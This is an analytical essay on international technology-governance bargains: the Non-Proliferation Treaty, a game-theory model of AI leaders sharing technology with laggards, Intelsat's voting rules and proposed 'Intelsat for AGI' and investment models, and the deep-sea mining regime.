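The promise not to acquire weapons has held up best. The treaty has 191 members. About 40 countries have the technical ability to build a bomb, but only nine have one. Of those nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Nobody can check that figure, and American promises to defend allies surely also helped.

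Civilian nuclear technology has also spread widely, and by 2004 almost 60 states were running or building power or research reactors. Inspection has worked less evenly. The IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check its nuclear work. Iran complains that the United States and Israel bombed facilities covered by those safeguards. Such attacks do little to encourage states to accept inspection.

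Disarmament has fared worst. American and Russian arsenals shrank after the Cold War, and a 1991 agreement limited each side to about 6,000 deployed warheads. But the nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to a count by the research institute SIPRI reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The two countries are now without agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). China is building up its arsenal faster, and France has announced that it will expand its own.

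In 1995, states without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressing for disarmament, which was the power to withhold their votes for renewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to continue it, and they extended it indefinitely. They can still leave the treaty.

Members review the treaty about every five years, and each final document needs unanimous support. The 2026 Review Conference ended on 22 May without one, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. The immediate obstacle was a line saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026), the American delegation insisted on the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The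 conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to submit the text for adoption.

Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. The issue was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East in 2015, a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation in 2022, and Iran in 2026. Chatham House agrees that Iran was the main cause in 2026, but thinks something else might have blocked the text anyway.

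The drafts suggest a deeper problem than Iran. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states working together to remove specific disarmament commitments, though they disagreed about almost everything else. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the cuts, including the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and criticism of growing arsenals. Also cut was the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep weapons indefinitely. A unanimous document would therefore have weakened the commitment to disarmament. The legal obligations remain in force, and the next conference is due in 2031.

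### Why a leader might share with a laggard

Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to ask when a similar bargain could hold between two states developing AI. One state starts ahead of the other in knowledge. Each round of the game then goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that hurts both states.
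3. A discovery that goes beyond what anyone knew before may turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner gets a benefit in every later round, and the loser pays a cost.
4. If nobody has made the breakthrough, the state with more knowledge can give some of it to the other.

Ordinary discoveries also bring benefits in every round. In one of the paper's examples, a discovery that only the leader has is worth 0.9 to it. If the leader shares the discovery, each state gets 0.45, so sharing halves the leader's benefit.

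Without a deal, both states do research, though a laggard may drop out if it falls too far behind. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it shares one older piece of knowledge with the laggard, which keeps the gap between them constant. The leader gains 0.9 from the new discovery and loses 0.45 by sharing the old one, so both states end up 0.45 better off per round. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends permanently and they go back to racing.

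The leader gains because it is now sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gives up its chance of getting there first but gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only one of them is trying out new technology.

### Why cash can fail

A single large payment from the leader does not keep the laggard out of the race, because the laggard can take the money and carry on. Regular payments are also flawed. The leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard does not, so the gap widens and the leader has less and less reason to pay.

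Suppose a leader would pay a laggard not to race: 10 a year if the laggard is one discovery behind, 6 at two behind, 2 at three behind and nothing at four, because by then the laggard is no longer a threat. A laggard that is three behind knows the money will soon stop, and would rather start racing while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and refuses to pay at three. The laggard now expects the payments to end one step earlier, so it races at two. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first payment, so they never make a deal.

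Sharing technology avoids this because the laggard keeps up. It can always threaten to resume the race, and that threat keeps the leader honest.

Cash can work in the model if discoveries come slowly, because the payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases only cash works. Technology sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. This may describe AI over the past few years, though nobody can be confident that the breakthrough is far off.

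Stafford and Trager mention but do not analyse another kind of compensation, letting the laggard use the leader's systems through an API. This would probably fail much as cash does, because the laggard would not learn to build such systems itself. A serious rival may also refuse the offer because the leader could cut off its access at any time.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

A laggard has to overtake the leader to make the breakthrough, because the discoveries that separate them have already turned out to be ordinary. A laggard one discovery behind needs at least two more, and one three behind needs at least four.

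In a numerical example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each round, and one new discovery in ten is the breakthrough. A leader working alone would therefore need 25 rounds on average to reach it (1 ÷ 0.04). If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a decent chance of winning. If it is two behind, both states prefer the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself and let the laggard try to catch up.

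Surprisingly, higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach. If the harm from losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the leader is no longer afraid enough of losing to share anything, whatever the size of the gap.

The gap does not always have to be in the middle. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a state far enough behind will drop out on its own, so a large gap is enough to prevent a race. If they are worth a lot, both states race regardless of the gap.

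Stafford and Trager think the 1968 treaty fits the middle case, because some countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away to value help with nuclear energy. This is plausible, but the fit is loose. The leaders in 1968 already had the weapon, while in the model nobody has made the breakthrough yet. They also faced more than a hundred countries at very different distances from a bomb, whereas the model has a single rival.

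### If they cannot check on each other

In the basic model each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two ways.

In the first version, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. It cannot openly use what it discovers, and an accident would reveal the research. Sometimes the laggard still gains by cheating, and a leader that expects this will not share its technology. But if the breakthrough is probably a long way off, or accidents are frequent or harmful, secret research is not worthwhile, and the deal can hold even though the leader cannot inspect the laggard.

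In the second version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. It cannot demand a share of something it does not know about, so the leader hands over one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. But an unlucky leader that has made no discoveries for a while may have nothing left to hand over. The laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating, so the deal collapses even though both sides were honest.

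In each version of the model, only one side lacks information about the other. Two AI powers would probably both have doubts about each other, and the paper does not test that case. Better information may not always help. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which presents a related model, finds that rivals who learn more about each other's capabilities compete less if those capabilities turn out to be far apart, but may race more dangerously if they are close.

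### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

The bargain in Stafford and Trager's model depends on the laggard remaining able to race. If the model is right, civilian nuclear help should bring countries closer to a bomb, so evidence that it did is not evidence against the model. It would count against the model if countries regularly accepted the help and still built weapons.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire nuclear weapons. A civilian programme trains engineers and supplies materials that a weapons programme can also use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

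Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that an energy programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb. But he argues that it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they counted different things. Fuhrmann studied civilian nuclear assistance and Miller studied nuclear energy programmes, and a country can receive a research reactor without ever building a power station. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government already thinking about weapons has an extra reason to ask for civilian help. And only ten countries have built a bomb (the present nine and South Africa, which dismantled its own), so a few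 cases can change the statistics.

Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme, though countries that never wanted a bomb may have been more willing to sign. The finding fits the model fairly well, since India had never joined and so had not made the promise that the bargain requires. After 1974 most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2020) found that some states joined the treaty to get the technology. A 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow is harder to reconcile with the model, because it linked weapons programmes to technical help from the IAEA itself.

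Miller's explanation supports the model's claim that laggards comply because they could be caught and would lose something valuable, but it gives no reason for leaders to keep their side of the bargain. The model also leaves out the promise to disarm, which the five nuclear-weapon states have kept worst. Other countries could punish them by building their own bombs, but this would be expensive and dangerous for those countries.

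Nuclear suppliers could hold back the most dangerous technology, such as enrichment plants, and still offer reactors. Baruch warned in 1946 that the line between dangerous and safe activities was not hard and fast. The line is harder to draw for AI, because the same general-purpose model can help run a hospital or attack its computers. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful. A leading AI state may therefore be less willing to share older technology than the superpowers were in 1968.

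## Intelsat: a technological leader accepts a falling share of votes

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites, which relay telephone calls and television across oceans, and it had the technology and money to build a global system alone. Instead, in 1964 it formed Intelsat, an international organization whose members jointly owned the satellites. The United States started with 61% of the votes and promised to renegotiate within a few years, although it expected to lose influence. Under the agreement that took effect in 1973, it could cast no more than 40% of the votes.

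### Why the United States wanted partners

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. He accepted two of their ideas, a Moon landing and a global satellite communications system. The satellite system promised a quick victory because the Americans were already ahead in that technology, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI. American officials also hoped to use the system to spread their country's culture in developing countries and keep them from becoming communist, and a system that the United States had simply imposed would have made poor propaganda.

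Technology and money were not enough for the United States to run a satellite system alone. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, so other governments had to build stations or let Americans build them. Governments also had to agree to reserve radio frequencies, which were assigned by an international body where each country had one vote. The United States therefore stood to gain less from going without a deal than its technological lead suggests.

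The telephone company AT&T handled almost all international calls from the United States, and in 1960 it told regulators that it planned its own global satellite system. Its satellites would have moved across the sky at medium altitude, so the system would have needed more satellites and much more expensive ground stations than one using geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. The government preferred geostationary satellites because they would suit poorer countries and military deployments. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. Officials also disliked the idea of a monopoly, and the State Department did not want a company negotiating with foreign governments on such a sensitive matter.

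In 1962 Congress passed a law creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries. It began work in February 1963 as a privately owned company, according to its anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978). Telephone and telegraph carriers got half the shares and the public got the other half. The president appointed three of the 15 directors. So the private company with the strongest plans for a satellite network never had the chance to refuse the international deal.

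### The voting rules of 1964

Each member had a quota that set its share of votes, costs and ownership. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of long-distance telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

The United States received a quota of 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each, according to the treaty text in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought gives the American figure as 60.1%, probably a slip, since the 19 quotas add up to 100% only with 61.0%. Later members could hold at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' quotas shrank proportionally to make room. The American share could therefore fall to 50.6%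 (61.0 × 0.83), close to the 50.5% that Forethought reports. Starting from 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%, leaving the United States without a guaranteed majority.

That majority let the United States block any decision. But on 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had brought into the talks as a counterweight to Europe, had 8.5 points between them. The United States therefore needed at least four more points from European countries.

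After 60 days without agreement, the required margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions about the first satellites. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply exactly that, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. As newcomers joined, the three countries' combined share could fall to about 7.1 points, and the United States would then need another partner. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

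### What members received for their capital

The treaty put the cost of the first satellites at $200 million. COMSAT raised that amount on the stock market in June 1964, so the United States did not need foreign capital to get started. The other members together paid 39%, or $78 million, and in return became part owners of the satellites.

They also got satellite service and a return on their investment. Intelsat set its charges high enough to cover running costs, repay the capital members had invested and compensate them for the use of that capital. A country with an 8% quota received 8% of the repayments and compensation, however much it used the satellites.

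European governments also wanted work for their own industries. When bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, Intelsat tried to spread contracts among member countries in proportion to their quotas. But few European companies could have matched an American bid in 1964, and those that could not had no claim to the work.

Access to technology came with similar limits. Forethought lists free access to all inventions and technical information among the benefits, but the text from Her Majesty's Stationery Office is narrower. Members could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts royalty-free, but only for Intelsat's own satellites and related equipment, excluding rockets. The United States thus shared satellite technology but kept control of the rockets, and for years the other members depended on it to put anything into orbit.

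### A fast deal now, a fairer one later

The two sides wanted control at different times. The Americans cared most about the first few decisions, especially the choice of geostationary satellites, and wanted an agreement before new transatlantic cables made satellites less profitable. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. They expected to bargain from a stronger position later, when the American lead had shrunk.

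Suppose full control of the early decisions is worth 60 to the United States and 30 to the Europeans, while full control of later decisions is worth 30 to the United States and 50 to the Europeans. (These numbers are invented.) If they divide control equally throughout, the United States gets 45 and the Europeans get 40. Both do better if the United States has 70% of the control at first and 30% later. The United States then gets 51 (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30) and the Europeans get 44 (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 50).

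The Europeans are better off with the interim deal only if the United States gives up control, so they face the usual commitment problem. If the United States kept 70% permanently, the Europeans would get 24. They should therefore take the deal only if they think the chance of that is below 20%.

The interim agreement set a target of January 1970 for a permanent one but had no expiry date, so the United States could benefit from delay. Forethought reports that American negotiators tried to make the interim rules last as long as possible. The Europeans had some protection, since any member could leave on three months' notice and take its telephone traffic elsewhere.

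Keeping the first talks small made them quicker. The United States kept them outside the United Nations because it feared that the Soviet Union would stall and that developing countries would demand one vote each. European governments negotiated as a bloc, which gave them more bargaining power but saved the Americans a long series of separate talks. The parties signed in August 1964, two years after Congress created COMSAT. Intelsat's satellites covered the world by 1969.

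### The American share falls

Members negotiated the permanent agreement between 1969 and 1971. It needed ratification by two-thirds of them, including countries with at least two-thirds of the interim quotas (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). The United States still had more than half the quotas, so it could have blocked the agreement and kept the old rules. It ratified anyway, perhaps because its partners could have left and the first satellites, which it cared about most, were already in orbit.

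The new agreement took effect in February 1973. Investment shares now followed each member's use of the satellites, but no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. Most important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors. The United States could block a proposal under this rule if it used its full 40%, but a proposal also passed if all but three governors supported it, regardless of their voting shares. On a board of about 20, the United States therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a proposal, whereas under the interim rules it had needed none.

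COMSAT also lost its role as manager six years later. Countries that wanted their own satellite systems had to consult Intelsat first, but its findings were only recommendations.

### Competition and privatization

American control of launchers had protected Intelsat's near-monopoly. In 1965 the White House banned launches of rival communications satellites from the United States, and Europe did not have a comparable rocket until 1979. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small.

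Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, and the first European regional system, Eutelsat, began operating in the early 1980s. President Reagan let American companies compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Competition on busy routes forced Intelsat to cut its prices. It had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, so prices also fell in poorer countries, where it had fewer competitors. Wealthy members grew less willing to support this arrangement. After the Cold War, the United States also had less need to court developing countries. Members privatized Intelsat in 2001, 37 years after it was founded.

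Intelsat chose its technology and reached global coverage while the United States still had most of the votes. Its history is therefore good evidence that a leader will accept a smaller share of votes later, but weaker evidence that it will share control of the decisions it cares about most.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might then join as an ordinary member.

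The project would hire one or more AI companies to build the system, and members would stop training the most advanced models outside it. The United States would have 52% of the equity and votes, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that follow the rules 10%. Other members could buy the remaining 23%, but shares bought by companies would carry no votes.

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. If only the founders' shares carried votes at first, the United States would have 78% of the votes (52 ÷ 67), enough to meet the first condition alone. Its partners would then be protected mainly by the second condition, which requires at least five of them to agree.

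They would also have physical safeguards meant to stop the United States from seizing the system once it works. Half the data centres would be on American soil and half in the other founding countries, with kill switches that every founder's leaders could use. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder part of the key, so that two-thirds would have to cooperate to unlock them. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, acknowledges in a footnote that the United States plausibly would not accept shared kill switches. It suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

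The proposal copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate later, in this case within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members renegotiated as the American lead was shrinking, but the United States could be much stronger at this renegotiation if the project has built AGI on its soil. Forethought recognizes that a country whose dominance is growing may be less willing to trade future influence for early control. Forecasts that the American share of compute will rise already make that trade less attractive to the United States.

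Forethought lists several reasons for the United States to join, including shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, a far stronger threat than any the Europeans had in 1964. Still, the note is marked as work in progress, and its author has become less sure that such a project is desirable.

### Shares in private companies

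In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model much closer to the present situation. One or more private companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. A single foreign country might own up to 20% of a company. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalize them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

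Bostrom argues that this would spread the gains more widely than an American government project would. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide, but that estimate covers stocks in general. Founders and early investors own large parts of some leading AI companies, so the coefficient for those companies could well be higher.

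Owning shares also may not bring much control. Bostrom gives the example of a company with 990 shares that carry one vote each and 10 shares that carry 1,000 votes each. Those 10 shares would have 91% of the votes. He would like votes to be widely spread too, but suggests that key parties, such as founders, might receive the shares with the most votes.

The two proposals ask existing holders to give up quite different things:

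| Holder | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Sole control of major decisions and half the project's data centres | The option to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or expel foreign investors |
| AI companies | The freedom to train the most advanced models independently, and ownership of models built for the project | Little if several companies compete; rivals could lose their independence if the government backs one |
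| Their current owners | Profits from advanced models, apart from contract fees and any stake in the project | Part of future profits and perhaps some control, if the companies sell new shares |

Companies would surely prefer Bostrom's model. Its weak point is that a later Congress could repeal the government's promise just when AGI had made the companies most valuable. Bostrom would make expropriation harder by placing data centres in several countries and giving influential people a financial interest in protecting the companies. This might help, but foreign investors would still depend heavily on American restraint.

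### Military use, leaks and private control

Intelsat carried mainly civilian traffic, and armed forces built separate systems for their secret communications. Separating civilian and military uses would be difficult with a general-purpose system such as AGI, and Forethought accepts that this makes a joint project harder. It suggests restricting full access to a few trusted allies, and hopes that AI might help members check that nobody was using the models for military purposes.

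Bostrom replies that rival states would have even stronger reasons to race against an American government project or a company closed to foreign investors. He concedes that shares alone would not persuade them to stop racing today. If the United States banned exports of its best systems, a Chinese investor would still receive dividends while China fell further behind. Stafford and Trager found that this is why cash payments often fail to prevent a race.

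Sharing control with more countries also creates more opportunities for theft. Splitting up the keys that decrypt the weights would help protect them in storage, but the project would normally have to decrypt them to run the model, and a country hosting the data centres might take them then. Kill switches could destroy the chips but not a copy of the weights that somebody had already moved. Under Bostrom's proposal, shareholders would never receive the weights, and the host government could vet the companies' staff. But a publicly listed company has to disclose more to its competitors, which Bostrom gives as one reason some leading developers have stayed private.

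In the 1960s the American government funded much of the satellite research and owned the launch technology, whereas private companies lead AI development today. Forethought expects the cost, energy needs and military importance of AGI to lead governments to get involved, but does not claim to know whether this will happen soon enough.

Bostrom sees private leadership as an advantage because his model can start with existing companies and laws. He points to American weapons manufacturers, which are private but under close government control. He also thinks that AI may advance too fast for ordinary regulation, and that officials might need to work inside the companies. Investors would then have to trust the same government to keep respecting their property.

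## Deep-sea mining: rules the first investors rejected, then had rewritten

Intelsat began with a small group of countries that already had the money and the telephone traffic. The rules for deep-sea mining, by contrast, came from a United Nations conference where developing countries had the majority, while companies from a few industrial states had most of the technology. The conference adopted the rules in 1982 over American opposition, and most industrial states did not join until a second agreement in 1994 removed nearly everything they had objected to. The United States, which had led the objections, still did not join. In 2025 a Canadian company asked the United States for permission to mine under American law alone.

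### What the 1982 convention asked of miners

Lumps of rock called nodules, rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on parts of the deep Pacific seabed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind". *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) notes that the Convention never defines this term. No state could claim that seabed, and a company that wanted to mine it needed a contract from a new body, the International Seabed Authority. The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise.

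Each applicant had to offer two sites. The Authority would keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant could mine the other. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had proposed this in April 1976 as an alternative to letting the Authority do all the mining.

Letting the Authority choose between two sites addresses the problem of private information, which had caused so much trouble in the oil fields. Suppose a company knows of three sites, worth 100, 90 and 40. If it offers the 100 and the 40, and the Authority takes the better one, the company is left with 40. If it offers the 100 and the 90, it is left with at least 90. Even if the Authority knows nothing and chooses at random, the company averages 95 from its two best sites and only 70 from the mixed pair. The company therefore does best by offering two good sites, and nobody has to agree on what they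 are worth. The drawback is that it must pay to explore both.

Companies found the other obligations harder to accept. They would have to transfer mining technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries, and pay an annual fee of $1 million. A ceiling on seabed production protected countries that mined the same metals on land. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine.

### Why the United States refused

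Kissinger had also offered some of this in September 1976, when he said the United States would help finance the Enterprise and agree to terms for transferring technology, so that the industrial states' lead would shrink over time. President Reagan's administration reviewed the whole draft in 1981 and rejected much of what Kissinger had offered. Other governments had negotiated for five years on the basis of those offers, but a new president could withdraw them.

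*The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) sets out the administration's objections. The administration feared that the Enterprise, which would have a right to private miners' technology and finance from member states, would drive those miners out or force them into joint ventures. Qualified American companies were not guaranteed a contract, and the United States was not guaranteed a seat on the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive body. A later review conference could impose amendments on a country without its consent.

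American officials objected to compulsory technology transfer partly because they thought it would set a bad precedent for other international organizations. A country that led in many technologies could lose more from that precedent than it would ever earn from seabed mining.

In 1982 the American delegation submitted 68 pages of amendments. Two days later the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, rejected them as a basis for talks. Twelve mostly smaller industrial states then drafted a compromise that would have met most of Reagan's demands, but the American delegation refused to consider it. On 30 April the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Nandan and colleagues report a view that more American flexibility might have produced a deal, since many delegations had seen the amendments as a delaying tactic. This is plausible, because the 1994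 agreement dealt with all the main points in the compromise.

### Two ways to protect an early claim

Companies had already spent money looking for nodules, and the 1982 conference tried to keep them inside the regime through a form of grandfathering. A separate resolution let early investors register as pioneers and receive the exclusive right to explore a site before the convention came into force. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote partly because it thought these rules favoured the United States.

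Industrial states had meanwhile begun to protect their investors without the Authority. Between 1980 and 1985 the United States, West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and Italy each passed a law for licensing seabed mining. These laws did not reserve sites, limit production or compel technology transfer. They imposed a levy for the benefit of "mankind", but at a much lower rate than the convention's. In 1984 eight states, including these six, agreed not to license areas that overlapped one another's claims.

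These laws improved a holder's no-deal payoff, but less than a secure title would have, because a licence bound only the countries that recognized it. The Group of 77, the Soviet Union and China insisted the licences had no legal force. In 1985, after the United States licensed areas that pioneers also claimed, the commission preparing for the Authority declared claims outside the convention "wholly illegal". France and Japan kept both options open. They had their own mining laws but were also registered pioneers, as were India, China and the Soviet Union.

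### Why both sides came back

The convention needed 60 ratifications to come into force. By 1989 it had 42, all but Iceland's from developing countries. Together these countries paid only 4% of the UN's budget, so they would have struggled to finance the Authority, let alone a mine. Private investment in seabed mining had almost stopped, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues* (2002), and most governments no longer expected commercial mining before the 21st century.

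Delay had therefore made the minerals less valuable to everyone, so conceding a share of them meant giving up less. Suppose mining would produce 100, and the 1982 terms would give developing countries 40 of that. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone with the technology will mine on those terms, they can expect 4. If new terms would give them only 10 but raise the chance to 60%, they can expect 6, so they gain even though they give up three-quarters of their share.

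Industrial states also had a reason to hurry, because once the convention was in force, its members could set up the Authority and its first rules without them. Delegates held 15 rounds of talks between July 1990 and June 1994, with about 30 countries taking part at first. The United States was sceptical at the start, and its secretary of state, James Baker, said it would join broader talks only if they had to lead to market-oriented results.

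### What the 1994 agreement changed

The result was the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, which overrides the 1982 text wherever the two conflict. It kept the common heritage principle and the reserved sites but removed most of what made them expensive for miners.

| Issue | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must transfer it to the Enterprise and developing countries | Buyers seek it on the open market or through joint ventures; miners and their governments must cooperate if that fails, but keep their intellectual property rights |
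| Production | A ceiling protects mines on land | No ceiling; trade rules limit subsidies |
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | Member states owe it nothing; it must start with joint ventures |
| Fees | $500,000 to apply, then $1 million a year | $250,000 to apply; later payments in line with those for mines on land |
| Amendments | A review conference can bind states that object | The normal treaty procedure applies |

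An applicant still gives up one of its two sites, but now does so when it receives its exploration contract, before it has spent much on either. It also gets the first chance to form a joint venture with the Enterprise on the site it gave up. If the Enterprise does not apply to use that site within 15 years, the applicant can apply to use it, as long as it offers the Enterprise a partnership.

### Three votes out of 36

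Most of the Council's important decisions still need a two-thirds majority, but the agreement also divides the Council into voting groups called chambers. One chamber consists of four large consumers or importers of the metals, and another of four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining. A decision fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three investor states can block a decision that the other 33 members support.

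An application to mine has even more protection. If the Authority's technical commission recommends it, the application normally succeeds after 60 days unless the Council votes it down. Rejection requires two-thirds of the Council, including a majority of every chamber. Oxman says three states in a four-member chamber can block a rejection, but under the agreement's wording two are enough, because the remaining two are not a majority.

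The agreement also reserves a seat for the state that had the largest economy when the convention came into force in November 1994. The seat will therefore stay reserved for the United States whatever happens to its economy, but the country can take it only if it joins.

These rules protect investors against a hostile majority, but they do not help investors who need the Council to act, because the Council must adopt the mining regulations by consensus and a single member can hold them up. The United States had foreseen this problem, and the agreement includes a deadline. If a country whose company wants to mine asks for regulations, the Council has two years to finish them. If it misses that deadline, it must still consider a pending application and approve it provisionally.

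### Russia's complaint about the pioneers

American mining groups had stayed out of the pioneer scheme and held licences under American law. The 1994 agreement treated them as financially and technically qualified if their government certified that they had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, including at least a tenth of that on finding and evaluating the site. The Authority then had to offer them terms "similar to and no less favourable than" those of the registered pioneers.

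Russia abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the agreement in July 1994, by 121 votes to none with seven abstentions. It objected that the new pioneer terms discriminated in favour of the United States. The terms are equal on paper, and the registered pioneers could even claim any better terms the newcomers got. But the registered pioneers had needed a certificate that they had met their obligations under the scheme, while the American groups had spent the same years outside it. The American groups lost nothing by staying out, so Russia had some reason for resentment.

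### Rescued or emptied?

Oxman concluded that the agreement substantially met the objections of the United States and other industrial states, and expected it to bring widespread membership. Nandan and colleagues also say it opened the convention to countries that would otherwise have stayed away. All these authors had an interest in the outcome. Oxman had been deputy head of the American delegation, and Nandan started the talks as a UN official, chaired the group that drafted the agreement and later ran the Authority. But they were right about membership. Britain, Germany, Japan and most other industrial states joined, and the Authority began with their money and participation.

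The opposite view is that developing countries kept the principle but lost the means to benefit from it. They no longer had a right to the technology or to a financed mine of their own, and their majority could not override a handful of investors. A reserved site is worth little to a country that cannot afford to mine it. Nauru and Tonga, for example, sponsored exploration of reserved sites by The Metals Company, the Canadian firm that later turned to the United States.

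The dispute remains unsettled after three decades because there has been no commercial mining, and so no income to divide. The International Seabed Authority (2025) was still asking its secretariat to develop the concept of a fund for sharing the proceeds. The 1982 terms would probably have produced no income either, since the companies with the technology would not have mined under them. The stronger criticism is that developing countries made concessions without a firm promise from the country that had demanded them.

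The Group of 77 did ask for some assurance, and the agreement could take effect only if at least seven of the states with early investments joined, five of them developed. This protected the Group against industrial states taking the concessions and then all staying out, but not against a single state doing so. The agreement took effect in July 1996 without the United States. Reagan's negotiator had said in 1982 that the Senate would approve a treaty that met the president's objectives. The Clinton administration signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never approved it.

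### The Metals Company turns to Washington

In June 2021 Nauru asked for mining regulations on behalf of The Metals Company's local subsidiary, which started the two-year clock. The deadline passed without regulations. The Council and a majority of states held that mining could not go ahead without them, according to a report by the campaign group Greenpeace (2026), and the Authority had approved no commercial mining contract under the two-year rule. The clause meant to protect investors from delay had failed the first time a company relied on it. Negotiators were still revising the draft regulations in the International Seabed Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026), prepared for a Council meeting that March.

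The company had already given up waiting and, in early 2025, turned to a 1980 American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. According to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), the United States claims that mining in international waters is a freedom of the high seas and that it may license companies to do it.

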